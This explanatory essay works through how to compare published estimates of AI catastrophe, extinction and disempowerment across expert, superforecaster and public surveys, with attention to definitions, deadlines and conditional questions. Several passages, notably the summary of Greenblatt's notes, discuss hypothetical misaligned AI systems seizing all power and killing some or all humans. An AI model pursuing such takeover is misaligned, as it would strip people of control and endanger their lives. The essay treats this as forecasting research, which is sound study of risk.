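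The catastrophe question was similar to the XPT's. Respondents answered it for a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also reports the experts' median estimates when they assumed neither scenario.

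| AI catastrophe, median expert | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The median estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. In their written rationales, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt safeguards before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

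The XPT made no assumption about progress, so the middle column is the right one to compare with it. The same organisation put almost the same question to both groups of experts, but the XPT's AI experts gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe by 2100 and LEAP's experts gave 5%. The lower figure from LEAP is surprising because AI had advanced faster than the XPT's experts expected. The most likely explanation is that the groups contain different people, since LEAP's experts include economists while the XPT medians come from specialists in AI. Opinion may also have shifted in four years. The gap between experts and superforecasters depends on which experts are used. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2.13%, which is about a sixth of the XPT experts' figure and less than half of LEAP's.

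For the catastrophe question, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave gives medians for experts only. It therefore does not show whether superforecasters still give a much lower figure than experts, or where the public stands. The summary does give all three groups' answers about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050:

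- superforecasters: 70%
- experts: 62%
- public: 35%

Superforecasters were below the AI experts in every row of the XPT table, but here they are 8 percentage points above them. Dividing the experts' 62% by the XPT's factor of 8 would have predicted a superforecaster median of about 8%. The lead may not mean much, because the group of superforecasters is small and the summary gives no margin of error. But the result shows that superforecasters are not sceptical of every kind of harm from AI.

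One possible reason is that superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened. Accidents and attacks that kill 50 people are common, and AI only has to cause one of them in about 25 years, whereas human extinction has no precedent. The expected causes fit this explanation. Forecasters most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The experts and superforecasters also agreed on the timing, giving even odds that such an event, if it happens at all, comes by 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031.

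The public's median estimate is about half that of the other two groups. It cannot be compared with the 27% of voters who called extinction from AI likely in The Argument's poll, because the 27% is a share of people rather than a probability.

### How groups can read the same words differently

Two groups can answer the same question with different events in mind. In Wave 9, they could easily have interpreted the requirement that AI directly cause the catastrophe in different ways. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI assuming rapid progress, and about 30% assuming slow progress. Respondents who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave a smaller share rejected this argument and treated the main non-AI dangers as separate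 risks.

Suppose terrorists release a virus they designed with an AI system's help. Two respondents who think the resulting pandemic equally likely could still give different answers, because one might count it as caused by AI while the other blames the terrorists. If experts tended to read "caused" broadly and superforecasters narrowly, part of the group effect would come from that difference in interpretation. The Institute's summary does not break the rationales down by group, so the size of that part is unknown.

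Careful definitions help, but respondents can still interpret them differently. Karger described a study in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger both put the probability of "powerful AI" by 2100 at about 90%. The definition required systems to exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Karger thought the two sides might still differ on how large an advance that would be. Conditions such as LEAP's rapid scenario have the same weakness. Respondents must imagine everything the description leaves out, including who controls the systems and how governments have responded, and people who worry about AI may imagine a more dangerous world.

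Groups may also read an unusual question differently. An earlier LEAP wave included such a question, and the Institute's report presented the result as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the panel had instead forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. A respondent might see a 30% chance of rapid progress and expect the 2030 panel to be nearly unanimous. The most likely share choosing "rapid" would then be close to zero, but a respondent who skimmed the question would probably write 30%. The Institute revised its report after the criticism. The Wave 9 catastrophe medians do not depend on that question, but it shows how a difference between groups could arise from reading habits alone. Superforecasters have long practice with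 exact question wording and may answer such a question literally, while others may answer the simpler question they expected to see.

The response format can also affect one group more than another. In the comments on the XPT announcement, an Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that switching from percentages to odds, which greatly changed the public's answers, would have affected tournament participants less. The employee reasoned that most experts already had settled views and that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. If that is right, asking for percentages could raise the public's figure much more than the superforecasters', and the resulting gap would look like a difference of opinion.

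## Matching the outcome: extinction, disempowerment or catastrophe

Many published comparisons set one group's figure for one outcome beside another group's figure for a different outcome. When one outcome includes the other, the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the wider one. Otherwise, neither figure limits the other.

### Which outcomes contain which

"Extinction or disempowerment" includes extinction, so if everyone in a group answers consistently, the group's median for the combined outcome must be at least as high as its median for extinction alone. Extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe under the XPT and LEAP definitions, because the population cannot fall from eight billion to almost nothing in 75 years unless more than a tenth of people die in some five-year period.

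Disempowerment and catastrophe overlap, but either can happen without the other. AI systems could take permanent control without killing anyone, which would be disempowerment alone. A catastrophe without disempowerment could be a pandemic, designed with AI, that kills a fifth of humanity but leaves the survivors in charge. A median of 25% for "extinction or disempowerment" therefore implies nothing about the chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

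The table below sorts five imagined futures. The term "existential catastrophe" comes from a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study, where it meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Imagined future | Extinction | Extinction or disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | More than 10% die within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
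| AI takes permanent control and nobody dies | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI takes permanent control and quickly kills a third of humanity, while the economy keeps growing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI-designed pandemic kills a fifth of humanity within a year, and society recovers | No | No | No | Yes |
| A war fought with AI weapons leaves 500,000 survivors, whose descendants never rebuild | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

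The last future is unclear in one column because the survivors have lost their prospects, but nobody has taken control from them. A public figure's p(doom) could belong in any of the columns. For example, Scribner gives Dario Amodei's as a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which is too vague to match to a specific column.

### How the safety leaders read "disempowerment"

The 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25% to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100 from any cause. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but there was a second cluster at 50% and above, including nine answers of 70% or more.

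Some of that spread may arise because respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence. Another counted only futures in which humanity loses control and few or none of its values survive, so deliberately handing over to a successor species with many of our values would not qualify. A third thought that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth found the term hard to define and asked how much control most people have over their own time even now.

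Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different answers. Suppose both see a 40% chance that AI systems end up making all the important decisions, and both think the systems would preserve human values in half of those cases. Leaving extinction aside, the one who counts any loss of control answers 40%, and the one who counts only the loss of human values answers 20%.

It is also unclear whether permanent rule by a few people counts. In the same survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Such a state would leave most of humanity powerless, but some humans would still be in charge. If many respondents included this outcome, part of the 25% reflects the risk of human dictatorship.

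ESPAI's question was narrower than the safety leaders' because it covered only "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", meaning losses of control roughly as bad as extinction. A gentle handover to AI systems that look after people well would hardly qualify, but it could count under the safety leaders' wording. Summaries often hide this difference by shortening both questions to "extinction or disempowerment". No experiment has measured how much the difference affects people's answers.

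The survey had no question about extinction alone, so the only evidence about it comes from respondents' comments. One respondent put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment. Another thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about. A third thought extinction quite likely once humans cede control. These comments suggest that some respondents attribute less than half of their probability to extinction, but three comments are too few to represent all 59 respondents.

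### An older question about the value of the future

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". For a loss caused by too little technical research on AI safety, the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. For a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

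Bensinger's outcome was broader than extinction or disempowerment, so although the 30% is close to the safety leaders' 25% in 2026, the two figures don't show that opinion in the field has hardly moved. A future in which humanity survives, stays in control and grows richer could still count if it fell far enough short of what was possible. One respondent complained that the question's wording could describe either the destruction of the world or a great future that might have been drastically better, and answered 20% as a compromise between the two readings. Another answered 50% to the question about AI systems' behaviour but thought the figure would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

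The 2021 question was narrower in other respects, because it required a particular kind of AI failure, while the 2026 question also covered nuclear war and every other cause. But the 2021 question had no deadline. These differences push the estimates in opposite directions, so the two medians cannot show whether safety researchers became more or less worried in those five years.

### The same forecasters on different outcomes

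Asking the same people about several outcomes shows more clearly how the choice of outcome affects the gap between groups. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a study that did this in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement, the size of the gap doesn't show how far experts and superforecasters differ in general. The change in the gap from one question to the next is more informative.

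The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's annual output stays below $1 trillion, or its population below one million, for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. If all humans chose to become digital beings, that would not count.

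After eight weeks of reading and debate, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The table adds their answers about other outcomes.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptical | Difference in points | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
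| Any of six severe harms before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the six harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

The six harms were:

- extinction because people misuse AI
- extinction that an AI system intends
- extinction by accident or as a side effect
- a fall in the population to below half its 2023 level
- very low well-being because people misuse AI
- very low well-being that AI causes without human direction

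"Very low" meant that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020 to 2022.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the two groups' forecasts as closer together for the death of 60% of people than for existential catastrophe. The ratio of the concerned group's median to the sceptics' does fall, from 167 to 32, but the gap between the medians grows from 20 to 31 percentage points. The sceptics' median rises about eightfold when the outcome no longer has to be extinction or permanent collapse, while the concerned group's rises by little more than half.

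The participants' arguments help to explain this. One sceptic put existential catastrophe at 0.2% and the death of 60% of humanity at 1.5%, arguing that killing 60% is a far lower threshold than killing everyone. A concerned participant replied, in effect, that the two thresholds are close, because AI systems willing to kill 60% of people would probably not care enough to spare the rest. The groups therefore disagreed both about how likely a disaster is and about how likely it is to wipe out humanity.

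#### Why the gap nearly closes

The study's most hopeful result is that the two groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to severe harm over the next thousand years. But this question covers a much wider outcome than the main one, and its deadline is 3023 instead of 2100. The third row of the table separates these two changes, because it has the wider outcome and the original deadline.

Widening the outcome while keeping the deadline at 2100 cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6. Extending the deadline to a thousand years then cuts it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the wider outcome accounts for about three-quarters of the narrowing. However, the wider outcome increases the gap by 7.5 percentage points, and only the longer deadline narrows it in those terms. The split is approximate because each median comes from at most 11 people.

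The longer period matters so much because the sceptics expect most of the harm to come late. Their medians were 12% for the years between 2100 and 2200 and 20% for the eight centuries after that, compared with 3% and 1% in the concerned group. (The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30%, because medians of separate answers need not add up. The 30% is what remains after subtracting their median for "none of these harms", 70%, from 100%.)

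The two groups also had different harms in mind. The concerned group's median for an AI system intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. For very low well-being because of human misuse, as under a worldwide surveillance state, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. Two groups can reach similar totals for a broad set of outcomes while disagreeing about most of the outcomes in it. The 40% and 30% are therefore evidence of common ground on the risk of serious trouble from AI, but they can't be used to compare the groups' views on extinction.

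#### Where disempowerment fits in

None of the six harms was disempowerment as such, but participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. To count, AI's lead in power over humanity had to be at least as large as humanity's lead over other species in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median year was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

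Participants who named a year implied that displacement was more likely than not by then. The typical concerned participant therefore gave displacement by 2045 at least a 50% chance, while the group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. Some participants said that displacement need not be bad. Asking these 11 people about displacement could produce a figure at least two and a half times as high as asking them about existential catastrophe, even if none of them changed their opinions.

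Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the study's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. In a typical takeover, he expects the economy to expand enormously and the AI systems in power to keep some humans alive, so the outcome would meet neither the output test nor the population test. The study's researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition that included permanent dystopias, but had struggled to find satisfactory criteria for judging whether one had occurred. They also thought that extinction and collapse covered much of the risk their concerned participants saw.

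In survey questions about loss of control, a strict definition leaves out futures that many people fear, while an undefined term lets respondents decide for themselves what to include, as the safety leaders did.

### From "extinction or disempowerment" to extinction alone

To compare the safety leaders' 25% with an estimate for extinction, one has to know how much of it belongs to extinction:

probability of extinction = probability of extinction or disempowerment × share that is extinction

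Without the share, we can infer only that the probability of extinction is at most 25%. Neither the safety leaders nor ESPAI's respondents gave a share, so it has to come from another source.

#### One estimate of the share

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt considers a scenario in which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that go badly against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. In that scenario, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of the people then alive to die on average.

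Greenblatt starts from the claim that such systems would kill everyone if they had no reason to keep people alive, probably as a by-product of rapid industrial expansion. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive to spare them could be enough. The systems might care a little about humans, or they might trade with other beings who do.

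He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for systems that actively want to kill people and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself, for a total close to 25%.

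The result depends heavily on the chance that AI systems would care at least slightly about humans. One reader accepted much of the reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. If the rest of the argument holds, that implies extinction in at least 85% of takeovers. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) instead based his estimates on sets of events that AI takeover or extinction might resemble. He also found AI control of the world far more likely than human extinction, and placed existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, between the two. His results give some support to a share well below 100%, although he too describes the exercise as rough.

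#### How far the result moves

The table applies four possible shares to the safety leaders' median and to the machine learning researchers' median for ESPAI's general version.

| Share that is extinction | Safety leaders, from 25% | Machine learning researchers, from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% (Greenblatt's estimate) | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 4.5% |

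Moving from the lowest share to the highest multiplies each result by nine, more than the fivefold gap between the two groups. The groups may also have different shares in mind. If extinction made up 10% of the safety leaders' figure and 50% of the researchers', both groups would be at 2.5%. If the shares were reversed, the leaders would be at 12.5%, 25 times the researchers' 0.5%. Using the same share for both groups assumes that they agree about what happens after a loss of control, which nobody has checked.

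Greenblatt's 25% is also not quite the share the formula needs. It applies to AI takeover, while the safety leaders' question also covered extinction without a takeover and, on some readings, permanent rule by a few people. Suppose the safety leaders' 25% consisted of 20 points for AI takeover, 2 for extinction by other routes and 3 for human dictatorship. The estimate for extinction would then be 7% (a quarter of the 20 points, plus the 2), close to the 6.25% in the table. The difference would be larger with more weight on extinction by other routes.

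Two of his definitions make his figure too high for this purpose. He counts extinction up to 300 years after the takeover, so a takeover in 2090 followed by extinction in 2150 would count, even though humanity would still exist in 2100. He also counts people as dead if AI has altered their minds beyond recognition without their consent, though most survey respondents would probably consider them alive.

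Multiplying medians can also give the wrong estimate for extinction alone. Suppose three people put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10%, 25% and 60%, and attribute 80%, 10% and 50% of that probability to extinction, respectively. Their estimates for extinction alone are 8%, 2.5% and 30%, with a median of 8%. Multiplying the median probability by the median share gives 12.5% instead. Avoiding this error requires each respondent's answers to both questions.

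The conversion is safest when both numbers come from the same person. In 2026, Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction. Shlegeris could truthfully give either 35% or 9% as his p(doom), depending on whether "doom" meant takeover or extinction.

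The formula can also convert an estimate for extinction into one for extinction or disempowerment. Dividing the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by a share of 25% gives about 1.5%, and dividing it by a share of 5% gives 7.6%. A low share may suit them better, since one argument for low estimates in the XPT was that people in remote places would be hard to kill. The harder a group thinks it is to kill everyone, the more its figure for extinction may understate its concern about losing control.

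### Why AI Impacts kept the wider wording

A question about extinction alone would have needed no conversion, but AI Impacts chose the broader wording because it was interested in every scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, including those with survivors. This makes sense for judging how much the danger matters. Greenblatt similarly argues that whether extinction follows 10% or 90% of takeovers should not much change what people do about the risk, because any survivors would have lost control of the future either way.

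AI Impacts warns that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, and thinks that literal extinction may account for only a small part of its respondents' figures. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written answers, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those dangers in conversation. The word "extinction" may also suggest different causes than "disempowerment" does, so a reader who sees only the shortened version could misunderstand both the kind of danger and the number of deaths.

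If AI Impacts is right, the upper rows of the table fit the machine learning researchers best, and the researchers' figure for extinction alone would be nearer 1% than 5%. A survey might still find a higher figure, because the formula assumes that respondents are consistent. ESPAI's respondents gave a higher median when the question named a narrower cause, and many chose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. Some people who answer 5% for extinction or disempowerment would probably also answer 5% for extinction alone. AI Impacts could find out how many by adding a version of the question about extinction alone to its next split-sample experiment.

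## Matching the time horizon and the assumed conditions

Surveys that ask about the same outcome may still cover different periods or rest on different assumptions. Evan Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" covers ten years. The XPT and LEAP set deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100, the safety leaders' question ran to 2100, and one version of the ESPAI question covered 100 years. The other ESPAI versions and YouGov's poll set no time limit. Even surveys with the same deadline cover different periods if they ran at different times. "By 2030" gave the XPT's participants about eight years and LEAP's about four and a half.

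People often compare such figures anyway. One reader commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the 2021 survey of safety researchers, compared its results with other published estimates while acknowledging that most were not directly comparable. One of those estimates covered only the years before 2070, and another covered the next 100 years.

### Why a constant-risk formula fails

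There is a standard formula for converting a probability from one period to another. If p(t) is the probability that an event happens within t years, the probability that it happens within T years is

p(T) = 1 − (1 − p(t))^(T/t)

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through t years without the event, and the exponent is the number of such periods in T years. For example, a 2% risk over ten years becomes 9.6% over fifty. The formula assumes the risk is the same every year. As *Survivorship curves and existential risk* explains, the chance of survival then declines exponentially.

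The XPT is a good test of this assumption because its superforecasters gave probabilities for several dangers by both 2030 and 2100. The table compares their medians for 2030 with their medians for 2100 (from Hadshar), scaled back to 2030 with the formula. Forecasting ended in October 2022, so the two periods are about 8 and 78 years.

| Superforecasters' question | Median by 2100 | Formula's figure for 2030 | Actual median for 2030 | Formula ÷ actual |
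|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from causes other than humans | 0.0043% | 0.00044% | 0.0004% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 0.42% | 0.5% | 0.8 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.0076% | 0.001% | 8 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 0.22% | 0.01% | 22 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.039% | 0.0001% | 390 |

The formula works well for natural extinction and nuclear catastrophe, which could happen in any year. For extinction from AI, it gives a 2030 figure 390 times higher than the superforecasters' own estimate. For the AI experts, it converts 3% by 2100 into 0.31% by 2030, about 16 times the 0.02% they gave. Because the error differs so much between the groups, the formula also distorts the gap between them. It would put the experts' 2030 estimate at 8 times the superforecasters', when the actual ratio was 200.

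*Survivorship curves and existential risk* separates ongoing "state risks" from one-off "transition risks", and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly distinguishes state risks from step risks. An asteroid strike is a state risk because the danger continues as long as humanity stays in its present situation. Extinction from a technology that does not yet exist is closer to a transition risk, because the danger is almost zero until the technology arrives and may fall again if humanity gets through the change safely.

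Accounting for when people expect the technology improves the conversion but still leaves a large error. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters were also asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Their medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. If the risk of extinction rose in proportion to those figures, 0.38% by 2100 would imply about 0.005% by 2030. That is far closer than the formula's 0.039%, but still about 50 times their actual forecast for 2030. They may have expected a long delay between AGI and any extinction, or thought that the earliest systems would be less dangerous.

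### Using shared dates and bounds

The safest comparison uses a date for which both groups gave an answer. If a survey asked about several dates, its figures also show how the estimated risk changes over time, which avoids having to assume that it is constant. For example, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the XPT's pandemic forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 to estimate how much the risk rises.

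For extinction from AI, the same approach gives an average risk of about 0.0015% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.007% a year from 2051 to 2100 based on the superforecasters' medians, which reflects their expectation that most of the danger will come late. The AI experts' medians imply about 0.05% and 0.04%, so the experts expected the annual risk to level off or fall slightly after 2050.

Without a shared date, an estimate for one deadline can still set a limit on another. Every future in which AI causes extinction by 2036 is also one in which it does so by 2050, so a consistent person's probability for 2036 cannot be higher than for 2050. This makes it possible to say something about Hubinger's figure, which runs to September 2036:

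- The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 1.1% for extinction by 2050. Their median for 2036 can be no higher, so Hubinger's figure is at least nine times theirs.
- Machine learning researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. Hubinger's figure is at least twice what they could consistently say about extinction in the next decade.
- The safety leaders gave a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment before 2100. Their figure for extinction by 2036 could be anything up to 25%, so the comparison does not show whether Hubinger is more worried than they are.

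The experts answered in 2022 and the researchers in 2023, so their opinions may have changed since. But the first two comparisons do not depend on any guess about how risk is spread over the years. A probability for 2050 is also a minimum for 2100.

### When an earlier deadline makes no difference

These limits hold for people who answer consistently. In practice, a group's median may not move when the deadline changes, as happened with ESPAI's 100-year version. That could be reasonable if respondents expect nearly all the danger to come before the earlier deadline. It could also happen because respondents round their answers or pay little attention to the deadline.

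Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who study forecasting, tested whether forecasters adjust their estimates to the time horizon. They asked some forecasters whether the Assad regime in Syria would fall in the next three months, and others whether it would fall in the next six. Regular forecasters gave almost the same answer for both periods, 40% and 41%. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, close to the 28% that their three-month answer would imply for six months if the risk were constant. If machine learning researchers behave like the regular forecasters, their 5% reflects a general level of worry, and shortening the deadline to 2050 might not lower it much.

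Superforecasters make such mistakes too. In the questionnaire after the XPT, they gave a 3.75% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2070, defined as world economic output exceeding its previous annual peak by more than 15%. They gave a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100. The AI experts gave 15% by 2070 and only 5% by 2100. Hadshar describes these answers as inconsistent, since growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The label "transformative AI" on the 2070 question may have made rapid growth easier to imagine. Naming loss of control may have had a similar effect in ESPAI.

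People seem to pay more attention to deadlines when they are asked about several at once. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. It estimated that 9% of the population considered this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. A YouGov poll around the same time set no deadline, and 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. The difference between 22% and 44% could reflect the missing deadline, but YouGov also used different answer labels and a different sample. All three figures are shares of people, so the formulas for probabilities don't apply to them.

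### Turning a conditional figure into an unconditional one

When a question assumes that human-level AI is built, the law of total probability converts the answer into an unconditional one:

P(extinction) = P(extinction if built) × P(built) + P(extinction if not built) × P(not built)

Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% if human-level AI is built by then, and at 0.2% if it is not, because weaker systems might still help to cause a disaster. The unconditional figure depends on how likely this person thinks human-level AI is:

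- With a 90% chance that it is built: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 9.02%
- With a 30% chance that it is built: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.2% = 3.14%

Two people who agree completely about the danger of human-level AI could differ almost threefold in their unconditional estimates if they disagree about how likely such AI is to be developed. Comparing one person's conditional 10% with the other's unconditional 3.14% would wrongly suggest that they disagree about the danger.

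In the XPT questionnaire, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and, assuming it arrived, a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 20% and 6%. Multiplying each pair gives 0.13% for the superforecasters and 1.2% for the experts, which is about 9 times as high. The experts' figure was about 1.5 times as high for the arrival of AGI and 6 times as high for extinction if it arrived. On these figures, the groups disagreed mainly about how dangerous AGI would be. This breakdown is rough because it multiplies medians, leaves out futures without AGI by 2070, and uses a conditional question that did not require AI to be the cause of extinction.

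The probability used in the formula must refer to exactly the event that the risk estimate assumes. In the XPT, superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, but a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 under the questionnaire's stricter definition. Multiplying a risk that assumes this stricter kind of AGI by the chance of Bostrom's affirmation would give too high a result. ESPAI's forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that outperform people at every task already assumes that science continues without major disruption, so Grace and colleagues did not measure an unconditional chance.

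Sometimes the condition and the time horizon change together. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about a report on AI systems that seek power. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 1%. In supplementary questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if AGI arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200.

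Multiplying the 6% estimate by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, which is a minimum for the unconditional risk by 2200 because AGI could also arrive after 2070. The unconditional estimate is therefore at least 2.4 times the 1% estimate, rather than six times, and the 130 extra years it covers could account for much of the remaining gap. The questions also differed in other ways. For example, the 1% estimate required all six premises of the report's argument to be true.

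#### When the condition hardly matters

Assuming that AGI will be built has little effect on the risk estimates of people who already expect it. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which AGI was 50% likely. Someone who is 95% sure of AGI by 2100 and gives an unconditional risk of 25% cannot consistently give more than 26.3% if asked to assume it arrives (25% ÷ 0.95). A sceptic who thinks AGI unlikely could give an estimate several times higher under the same assumption. A conditional question can therefore narrow the gap between two groups even if nobody's views have changed.

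Assuming that powerful AI arrives by 2100 would not have narrowed the gap between the concerned and sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, report that the concerned group gave an 88% chance of powerful AI by that date and the sceptics gave 90%. If an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing the groups' median estimates of catastrophe, 20% and 0.12%, by these chances gives 22.7% and 0.13%, and the ratio between the groups stays at about 170. They disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, including how soon it would far surpass humans in every relevant domain.

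Expected dates for AGI also explain little of the disagreement among the safety leaders. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation.

### Conditions, named causes and policy assumptions

Questions about AI risk often contain phrases that look similar but change the answer in different ways. "Assuming human-level AI is built" is a condition, "caused by human inability to control AI" names a cause, and "assuming companies proceed unimpeded" is a policy assumption about how people will respond to the danger.

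Someone might consider 100 equally likely futures up to 2100. Human-level AI exists in 80 of them, and in 40 of those, companies developed it unimpeded. AI causes extinction in 10 of the 80 futures with human-level AI, including 8 of the 40 with unimpeded development, and in none of the other 20. Loss of control causes 7 of the 10 extinctions. This person's beliefs lead to four different answers, depending on the survey question.

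| Question about extinction from AI by 2100 | Futures counted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Condition: human-level AI is built | 10 of 80 | 12.5% |
| Named cause: loss of control | 7 of 100 | 7% |
| Policy assumption: companies build it unimpeded | 8 of 40 | 20% |

When a survey question assumes a condition, respondents consider only the futures in which it holds, which can raise or lower their estimates. Removing the condition from an estimate requires the probability that it holds. When a question names a cause of extinction, respondents still consider every future but count only the extinctions due to that cause, so naming it can't raise a consistent respondent's estimate. Converting that estimate to one for extinction from any cause requires the share of extinctions that the named cause accounts for.

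A policy assumption needs separate attention from other conditions because it can exclude the measures that people expect to reduce the risk. Someone could answer 20% on the assumption of unimpeded development but think that governments will probably intervene. Quoting the 20% as a forecast would misrepresent that person's view. Readers could also make the reverse error. Maxwell reported that Hubinger's 10% applied "without proper safeguards", which could lead readers to mistake an estimate of what will happen for an estimate of what would happen if nobody acted.

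### The Harvard event survey

A March 2026 survey at Harvard University shows how easily such an assumption can be overlooked among other changes. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then led a discussion that included counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

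The main question repeated the general version of the ESPAI question and told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose from seven bins, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", instead of writing a number. The median answer was in the 40–60% bin before the event and in the 60–80% bin afterwards. Kestin and Soares report these medians as the bin midpoints, 50% and 70%.

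The audience's median before the talk was thus about ten times the 5% that machine learning researchers gave in 2023, and its mean of 50.5% was about three times theirs. The added assumption probably raised the answers, but several other things differed as well:

- **The people.** The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. About half worked outside academia, and only 10 of the 89 described their knowledge of the subject as expert.
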